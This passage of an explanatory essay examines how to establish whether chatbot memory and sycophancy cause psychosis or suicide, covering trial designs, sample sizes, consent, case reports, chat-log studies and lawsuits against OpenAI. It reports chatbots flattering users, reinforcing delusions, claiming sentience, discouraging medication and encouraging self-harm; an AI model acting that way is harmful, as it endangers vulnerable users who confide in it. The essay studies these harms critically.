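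Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message, which they wrote before the persona had replied. Of the 9,092 users whose opening message had a clear purpose, 36% began with social chat, emotional talk or role-play. A memory trial could sort users the same way to find its lonelier users without a questionnaire. But Li and colleagues measured how much people used the chatbot and how many files it made for them, so we don't know whether the extra conversation helped or harmed them.

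### Users who quit, switch or go elsewhere

The results of such a trial apply only to people who chose the companion app. If a general assistant ran the same trial, comparing its memory-on group with the companion app's would reintroduce self-selection.

Users can also undo their assignment. If the app has a memory switch, some of the memory-off group will turn memory on, and they won't be typical users. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, only the treatment group's chatbot remembered measurements from a wearable device, and one control participant wished theirs "had longitudinal memory". *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people about using chatbots for emotional support. Some felt heard because the chatbot knew their backstory, while others wanted to vent without leaving a record. The company could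 lock the switch, but then more of the people who want memory may leave for a rival app that has it.

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever they do afterwards. If Owen is randomly assigned to have memory off and spends the spring on a rival app that remembers everything, his breakdown still counts in the memory-off group. This suits the company's decision about whether to remove memory, because removing it for good would also send some users to rivals. The analysis is less useful to a regulator considering a ban on memory in every app, because users would then have no rival with memory to switch to, and the trial could understate what the ban would achieve.

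Comparing only the people who stayed can make memory look harmful when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 6,000 steady users with a 1% risk of harm and 4,000 vulnerable users with a 5% risk, and that neither memory nor quitting changes anyone's risk. With memory on, 10% of each kind quit. With memory off, 10% of the steady users still quit, but half of the vulnerable users quit because they wanted an app that remembered them.

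| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms among all of them | 260 (2.6%) | 260 (2.6%) |
| Users who stayed | 9,000 | 7,400 |
| Harms among those who stayed | 234 (2.6%) | 154 (2.1%) |

The error in the bottom row makes a harmless feature look dangerous, but the same error can also hide a real harm. For example, Owen stops using the app when he goes into hospital in June, so an analysis of accounts still active in July would leave him out.

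To count everyone, researchers must find out what happened to each user, including those who left, and this is very hard to do well enough when the harm is rare. If one user in 1,000 comes to harm and researchers lose track of one in 100, the missing people outnumber the people harmed ten to one. Surveys inside the app miss people who have deleted it, but hospital records can include them. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) call for linking chat transcripts, with consent, to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

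### Letting some users choose

Memory might mainly harm the people who want it. The three-group trial can't test this because it doesn't record which setting each person would have picked.

Medical researchers use preference trials for this purpose. Chen and Wang (2023) describe four designs in *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*. Two of them let people who have a preference, or who refuse randomization, take the treatment they want, which makes much of the comparison ordinary self-selection. The other two randomize people twice, first to a choice group or an assignment group, and then, within the assignment group, to a treatment.

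Suppose an app did this with memory, and 60% of the choice group picked it. The table shows invented harm rates per 1,000 users.

| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Choice group | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Assignment group | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Since chance formed the two groups, about 60% of the assignment group would have picked memory as well. The people assigned memory off are therefore a mixture: 60% wanted memory, and 40% didn't. From the choice group, we know that people who don't want memory and don't have it come to harm at a rate of 0.5. The rate *x* for people who wanted memory but didn't get it must satisfy

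0.6*x* + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

so *x* is 1.0. People of the same kind who have memory come to harm at a rate of 2.0, so memory doubles their risk. The same calculation for the people assigned memory on gives a rate of 0.5 for those who didn't want it, so memory does nothing to them. An ordinary trial would have reported an average increase of 0.6 and missed that free choice directs the whole harm at the people who choose it.

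The calculation assumes that people who want memory fare the same whether they choose it or are randomly assigned it. That could be wrong if choosing itself benefits people. Chen and Wang found six two-stage trials in mental health and addiction. In one, which compared talking therapy with yoga for worry in older adults, whether people got the treatment they wanted mattered almost as much as which treatment they got (1.54 points against 1.60). Across the six trials, 18.3% of people dropped out when they could choose and 28.7% when they couldn't. A gap like that would also distort the calculation, unless researchers could still trace the people who left.

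A simpler method is to ask all new users which setting they prefer and then randomize them anyway. Their answers may be less reliable than the choices people make in a choice group. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) warns that people who know how their answer will affect their treatment may answer strategically. People in a choice group get the setting they pick, so they have no reason to misstate their preference.

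Stated preferences also help when the company randomizes users among several models and lets them switch. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) covers trials in which anyone who rejects their assigned option switches to their stated favourite. Researchers can then compare the favourite with each alternative, but only for people who would accept that alternative if assigned it.

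### Flipping a coin for each memory

Even with clear evidence that memory raises the risk, an engineer wouldn't know which part of memory to change. To find out, she could randomize individual adaptations within each user's conversations, a design behavioural scientists call a micro-randomized trial.

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each practice session, the software randomly assigned the student one of four review activities. The median student received seven of these assignments over five weeks. On a seven-point scale, students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on particular replies 1.29 points higher than general reflection without feedback.

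In Owen's app, the coin flip would come whenever the memory software was about to give the model the line about his neighbours. Heads, the model receives the line, and tails, it doesn't. Researchers then measure something that can change quickly. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to keep chatting. The trial estimates

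E[Y(past flips, line included) − Y(past flips, line left out)]

which is the average effect of including a line this once, given however the earlier flips happened to fall.

Repeated coin flips can miss harm that builds up over months, as can rotating memory systems from session to session. Quick outcomes can also mislead. Louie's students used strong questions less in the practice conversation that followed the activity they rated highest. People can also drop out at every flip, and the students rated only 91 of the 171 practice sessions.

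Randomizing at sign-up can show whether memory leads to breakdowns, and randomly leaving out individual memories within the memory-on group can suggest which ones to stop using. If only one memory in twenty is left out, this barely changes the policy that the larger trial is testing.

### How many users it would take

Suppose that 1.0 in 1,000 users come to serious harm with memory off and 1.5 in 1,000 with memory on. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

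n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0015, n is about 78,000. The researchers would expect about 78 harms in one group and 117 in the other.

| Situation | Rate per 1,000, memory off | Rate per 1,000, memory on | Users per group |
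|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their setting | 1.0 | 1.5 | 78,000 |
| Half the memory-on group turn it off | 1.0 | 1.25 | 282,000 |
| Half the memory-off group turn it on | 1.25 | 1.5 | 345,000 |
| Everyone keeps their setting, but each group has 1 false alarm per 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 141,000 |

Switching increases the number of users the trial needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two groups' rates. If half of one group switch, the difference halves and the trial has to be roughly four times as large. If half of both groups switch, the rates are identical and no trial would be large enough to detect an effect.

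With fewer than 5,000 people in each group, the Agnes trial could have expected about five harms in one group and seven in the other. The largest company could recruit far more people quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer products, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, up 200 million in two months. If that growth is a fair guide to sign-ups, about 3.3 million people join each day. Two groups of 78,000 would fill in a little over an hour, and two groups of 282,000 in about four hours. A small companion app might need years to recruit that many people.

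The assumed harm rates are close to some published rates, though those rates don't measure harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.7 in 1,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 in 1,000 have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion users, that would be about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week.

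Using these signs as the trial's outcome would be convenient because the company can already detect them, but the results could be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector sensitive enough to be useful also raises false alarms, and the last row of the table shows their effect. A worse problem, which more users wouldn't fix, is that the memory-on group could show more signs of crisis without having more crises. People who quit can't show signs in a chat, and memory may lead those who stay to confide more, as Akbulut and colleagues found some evidence of in chat logs.

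### Consent and suspected risk

Whether a trial can ethically give memory to a man like Owen, when it might make him ill, depends largely on what he would have had otherwise. If the app already gives memory to every new user, the trial exposes nobody to more of it, and the memory-off group gets less. If memory is a new feature, the delayed group only has to wait for it. It would be much harder to justify giving people a model that the company believes is more sycophantic than its current one.

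Delay is the mildest option because nobody loses the feature for good. But the groups can be compared cleanly only until the delay ends, and a three-month delay would have ended in April, two months before Owen's breakdown. Keeping memory off also has risks, because the app can't check on a user who talked about suicide the night before.

*Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* suggests that it may be permissible for doctors to give patients a treatment other than the one the patients prefer, because doctors often know more. A company that doesn't know whether memory is harmful can't use that justification. It needs users' consent, and a clause in the terms of service isn't enough. It should tell new users that it will assign their memory setting at random, that researchers will look up their later hospital admissions, and that they can leave the study and keep the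 app. A detailed warning about delusions might change what users type, but concealing the suspected risk would be worse.

Asking for consent changes who takes part. *Randomised trials comparing different healthcare settings* compares two English trials of cardiac rehabilitation. The trial that offered only randomization recruited 43% of eligible patients, while the one that also let people choose recruited 82%. Both randomized about 40%, so offering a choice mainly added people whom researchers could observe but not include in a fair comparison. If only one new ChatGPT user in ten agreed to take part, OpenAI would have to ask about 1.6 million people, or half a day's growth. The comparison would still be fair, but it would apply only to people who agree to take part, and someone who suspects that his neighbours record his calls may well refuse.

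Medical trials usually have an independent board that checks the results as they come in and stops the trial if one group is doing much worse. In this trial, a board would offer limited protection. If memory raised the risk of harm by 50%, the increase the trial is designed to detect, the board would expect about 39 harms with memory off and 59 with it on by the halfway point. That is a difference of about two standard errors. Rules for stopping early often require nearly three, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. The board would therefore need to see about 70 harms against 39 before it stopped the trial. It would catch a near-doubling of the risk, but probably not a 50% increase.

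Fast recruitment makes this worse. If all 156,000 people join within an hour or two, everyone will have been assigned to have memory on or off before anyone has had time to fall ill. At 1,000 new participants a day, recruitment would take five months, and researchers could use evidence of harm to early users to protect later ones.

A board that watches totals also can't help an individual user in crisis. The company would have to respond to warning signs in individual accounts, in the same way for every group, and it may not have the staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

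### Who holds the data

The company knows which users got which setting, and health services know who was admitted to hospital. Neither should analyse the trial alone, least of all the company, which could lose a lot of money if memory turned out to be harmful.

The main analysis needs only the number of people and the number of harms in each group. An outside research body could receive the list of assignments from the company, match it to hospital records in a secure system and publish the totals without anyone having to read a chat. Morrin and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, such as storing names separately from the data and strictly controlling access.

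If researchers do want to know what people talked about, they can use software for some of the analysis. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without human review. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals, which is another reason to expect an average effect to hide what happens to a few people.

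In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymized insights about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support with Transluce, which evaluates AI systems. Giving outsiders a list of which users got which memory setting, so it could be matched to medical records, would be a much bigger step.

### Whether companies should run these trials

The best argument against such a trial is that it may be too slow. By the time a six-month trial has results, the company may have replaced both the model and the memory system. Applying every update to all groups keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies to memory as it worked with models that may no longer be in use. A company can also often fix a bad behaviour without waiting for proof that it hurts people. OpenAI didn't need a trial measuring hospital admissions to decide that ChatGPT should stop affirming delusions, and it estimates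 that its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

That argument works for changes with little downside. If the software drops a "may be" when it saves a suspicion, an engineer should correct it. Memory as a whole is different, because many people like it and it may help some of them. Model tests can't show whether those benefits outweigh the harms, and comparisons between people who turned memory on and people who turned it off are too confounded to show this either.

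Companies already run experiments of this kind, which also weakens the ethical objection. Agnes AI randomized thousands of new users to a persona designed to be more engaging and found that they talked to it more. Counting hospital admissions in such a test would require consent and more users, but it wouldn't make the persona more dangerous. For a large company that is about to launch a new memory system anyway, delaying it for some users would be a small burden compared with the value of learning whether the system causes hospital admissions.

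## Case reports and lawsuits: causation in a single person

Doctors and courts usually have to judge one person at a time, without a comparison group. They work from the person's history, the chat logs, and what happened when the conversations stopped.

### What the case reports describe

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then asked it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Seven months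 after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before she came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. But she had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took a prescribed stimulant, and had just had a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot is one of several possible causes.

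Like Owen's doctor, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who co-wrote that report, thinks heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares it to the many showers one of his patients takes when manic, which don't cause the mania. He says a chatbot might also worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway. He thinks it is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure. Østergaard's patient had a clean history, but he may still have been vulnerable, because first manic episodes often come at his age, in early adulthood.

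The feedback-loop account in *Technological folie à deux* rests on similar material, namely press reports and comparable patients whom two of its authors had seen in British clinics. The authors accept that causality is difficult to infer from the anecdotal reports. They also ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulations are evidence about how a model responds to paranoid messages, but they can't show whether a chatbot makes a person ill. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, suggest that chatbots are a new kind of stress that can trigger psychosis in a vulnerable person, but they expressly make no causal claim.

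Literature reviews can make the evidence look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but these are 35 publications. One is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, another is a review of 36 cases from the media, and some are opinion pieces about no particular patient. The same person could also appear in both a press review and a case report.

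One of their entries is much stronger evidence than the rest. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history became paranoid and had hallucinations after he acted on a chatbot's misinformation and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Bromide poisoning is a known cause of these symptoms, and doctors can measure bromide in the blood, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on timing alone. Doctors have no comparable test for a delusion that develops over months of a chatbot agreeing with its user.

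### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. One of them had died by suicide. The researchers found the 19 people through a survey for people who felt harmed, a support group and journalists. A model labelled each message, and its labels agreed moderately well with human raters' labels. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time.

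The logs are direct evidence that chatbots sent dangerous replies to people in crisis, but much weaker evidence that the replies caused the crises. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, and had no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, so we can't tell whether flattery, for example, was more common in these conversations than in harmless ones. They also had few formal diagnoses or other health records. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

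### The 61% figure

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, and the researchers call such cases AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

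Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 harmless users. But 16 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of those in their first psychotic episode must have been. Being in a first episode therefore did not mean that a patient had been healthy before using a chatbot. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

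The categories came from a typology that John Torous co-wrote. He told Harvard (2026) that what emergency departments and clinics are seeing "seems very different" from what worries people in the popular press. The Vanderbilt figures fit his impression.

The 61% figure is the share of AI psychosis patients who were in a first episode, not the risk that a chatbot user will become psychotic. Self-selection could explain why first episodes are so common. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News for *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Doctors may also ask new patients about recent habits more carefully than patients they have treated for years. Most importantly, the study put patients in the AI psychosis group because their notes suggested that a chatbot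 had made them worse, so it can describe the cases that clinicians blame on chatbots but can't test whether the clinicians are right.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 23 of the 40 months studied, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the extra eight, but so could growth in chatbot use or in doctors' awareness of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

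### Timing, transcripts and recovery

If a delusion clearly began before the first conversation, the chatbot didn't start it, though it may have made it worse. A delusion that began afterward is weaker evidence that the chatbot did start it, because so many people use chatbots that some will coincidentally fall ill soon after their first conversation. If 100 million people took up heavy use in a year, and 3 in 10,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, about 4,600 of the new users would fall ill within eight weeks of starting, and each case could produce a convincing story that the chatbot was the cause.

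A transcript can show who raised an idea first and whether the chatbot challenged it, which is enough to refute some claims. The January logs would disprove any claim by Owen's sister that the app had invented the story about the neighbours. The missing "may be" would also disprove any claim by the company that the app had only repeated his words. But a transcript can't show what he would have done after a different reply, and it leaves out what else was happening, such as how little he slept.

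Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot suggests that the chatbot contributed to their illness, but people rarely change only one thing. Østergaard's patient recovered after hospital treatment with sedatives, and manic episodes eventually end anyway. Abesadze and colleagues summarize the case of a 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic medication. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections, worked with him on safer chatbot use and helped him reconnect with people. The injections alone could explain much of his improvement. If someone doesn't recover after stopping, the chatbot may still have contributed, because a delusion can outlast whatever started it.

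Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a side effect also check whether the effect returns when the patient takes the drug again. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* relapsed while using a chatbot again, but she had also stopped taking her medication. Someone relapsing for other reasons may well go back to the chatbot.

### Why cases have no denominator

To find out whether heavy chatbot users are at higher risk, a researcher needs four numbers: how many users became ill, how many stayed well, and the same two numbers for comparable people who didn't use chatbots. Case reports provide only part of the first number, and nobody publishes them about users who stayed well.

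Bergson's study does have a denominator, but it is everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt, including people who never used a chatbot, so the resulting rate of 0.013% does not measure the risk of using one. The rate is also hardly comparable to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, although Bergson and colleagues say the two converge. Their rate counts patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users in a single week.

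A case-control study would be an inexpensive improvement. Researchers could ask patients with a first episode, and similar people without one, how they had used chatbots in the months before. They could then estimate how strongly chatbot use is associated with illness, though self-selection would still be a problem and people who had fallen ill might remember their use differently.

Cases can still establish that a chatbot sometimes endorses delusions over many weeks, which is enough reason for a company to investigate.

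### What a perfect trial would say about Owen

Suppose a flawless trial had established the harm rates in the earlier worked example, where 6% of vulnerable users come to harm with memory on and 5% with memory off. Owen was vulnerable, had memory on and came to harm. We want to know the probability that he would have stayed well with memory off. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how far such data can narrow the range of possible values for that probability.

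Take 10,000 vulnerable users. Let *c* be the number who come to harm only with memory on, *p* the number who come to harm only with memory off, and *d* the number who come to harm either way. The trial gives two equations:

*c* + *d* = 600

*p* + *d* = 500

Subtracting the second from the first gives *c* = *p* + 100. The trial can't reveal *p*, the number of people whom memory protects, but *p* can't be less than 0 or more than 500, so *c* lies between 100 and 600. Of the 600 people harmed with memory on, memory therefore caused the harm in at least 100 (one sixth) and at most all 600. If *r₁* and *r₀* are the harm rates with and without memory, the bounds are

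max(0, (r₁ − r₀) / r₁) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − r₀) / r₁)

With 0.06 and 0.05, the lower bound is 0.01/0.06, or one sixth. The upper expression is 0.95/0.06, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1.

If we also assume that memory never protects anyone, *p* is zero and the answer is one sixth. This is the monotonicity assumption again, applied to harm instead of use. It is hard to defend here because memory could help an app check on a suicidal user.

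The figure of one sixth also leaves out people who would have been harmed anyway but were harmed sooner because of memory. If a person broke down in March because of memory but would otherwise have broken down in May, he belongs to *d*, since he would have come to harm within six months either way, but he still lost two months of health because of memory.

These bounds are for the average vulnerable user, but Owen chose his app. Suppose half of all vulnerable users turn memory on when they are free to choose, and 10% of them come to harm, compared with 2% of those who leave it off. The trial found that 5% of all vulnerable users would come to harm if nobody had memory. The half who leave it off contribute 1 percentage point to that (half of 2%), so the half who turn it on must contribute the other 4, which means that 8% of them would have come to harm anyway. Memory raised their rate from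 8% to 10%, so the minimum probability that it caused a given harm among them is one fifth. Using 2% as the counterfactual would have given four fifths, mostly because of self-selection.

### What the law counts as a cause

The details vary between places, but most civil courts start with but-for cause. The plaintiff has to show, usually as more likely than not, that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. As in a randomized trial, the answer depends on the comparison. If the company's fault was to save Owen's suspicion as a fact, the comparison is with an app that saved it as a suspicion, and Owen might have broken down with that app too.

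Courts also ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In California, where families have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial but needn't be the only cause. Conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception covers two causes that were each enough to produce the harm alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. This exception would help Owen's sister only if the app would have made him ill even without his existing vulnerability, which seems unlikely.

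In cases about drugs and chemicals, American courts separate general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm in people, from specific causation, meaning that it caused the plaintiff's harm. The imaginary trial would prove general causation, since the difference between 6% and 5% isn't due to chance, but it would leave specific causation open. If memory never prevents harm or hastens harm that would have happened anyway, the probability of causation passes one half only when the product more than doubles the risk, here from 5% to above 10%. Some courts therefore look for a doubling. But a smaller increase doesn't prove that the product probably wasn't the cause, because the trial's figure of one sixth is only the minimum probability of causation.

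Defendants are also liable for the full harm they cause to an unusually vulnerable victim. If a careless driver causes a minor collision and the other driver's brittle bones break, the careless driver is liable for the fractures even if a healthy person would have been unhurt. This rule concerns how much harm the defendant pays for, and the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant caused it.

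Evidence that someone was vulnerable before he used a chatbot therefore defeats some claims and leaves others standing.

| Claim | Does earlier vulnerability defeat it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was the only cause | Yes |
| The case shows that chatbots make healthy people psychotic | Yes |
| He would have stayed well without the chatbot's fault | Only if he would probably have fallen ill anyway |
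| The chatbot made an existing illness worse, or brought it on sooner | No, though the company may owe only for the added harm |
| The company owes for all the harm it caused, though a sturdier person would have suffered less | No |

A user's vulnerability can even strengthen the case against a chatbot. In the worked example, steady users have a 1% risk with memory on or off, so the minimum probability that memory caused a steady user's harm is zero. For a vulnerable user, the minimum is one sixth. If the company proved that Owen was vulnerable, it would also show that he belongs to the group its memory system harms.

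### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself, as Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. According to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*, his family says in the suit that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and hobbies and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. They say it replaced almost all his human company. If these allegations are true, the chatbot may have contributed both through what it wrote and by displacing people who might have noticed he was in danger.

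OpenAI denied causation in a court filing that November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's statement that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In the filing, OpenAI argues that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. A history of suicidal thoughts makes suicide more likely, but it doesn't show that he would have died anyway, because most people who have such thoughts don't die by suicide. The same history could also help the family if they can show that he told ChatGPT about it and it still responded badly.

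OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). If a jury accepts that number, it is evidence that the product often responded properly, but it doesn't show what effect the other messages had. The family could also argue that a product with reason to refer a teenager to help 100 times should have ended the conversation.

OpenAI's further defence, that Adam misused the product, is mainly about responsibility rather than causation. A person can break a product's rules and still die because of its design. A court may then put some or all of the blame on the user, especially if the company couldn't have foreseen the misuse.

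### The other suits

Some plaintiffs make earlier illness part of their claim. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Since he doesn't say that ChatGPT caused his illness, OpenAI couldn't defeat this claim by proving he was already ill. He would still have to show how the episode would have gone with better safeguards.

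A woman alleges in a federal lawsuit in Florida that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept both arguments and dismiss the suit without deciding whether his conversations with ChatGPT affected him.

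The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide, blames ChatGPT for persuading his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had also written about the suffering of "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The shared vocabulary is evidence that the conversations were on his mind, but it can't show whether they led him to despair or he was already in despair when he sought them out.

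Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, announced that suit and two others on 16 October 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts it among 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. These suits are no better than 33 case reports as evidence of how often harm occurs, because families sue only when something has gone badly wrong.

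Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't eight independent investigations. States may have less to prove about causation than families do. A state suing a company for misleading the public about safety, for instance, often doesn't need to show that the product made any particular person ill.

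By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether ChatGPT caused a user's death or psychosis. The best-known early ruling came in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The two sides later agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence on what caused his death.
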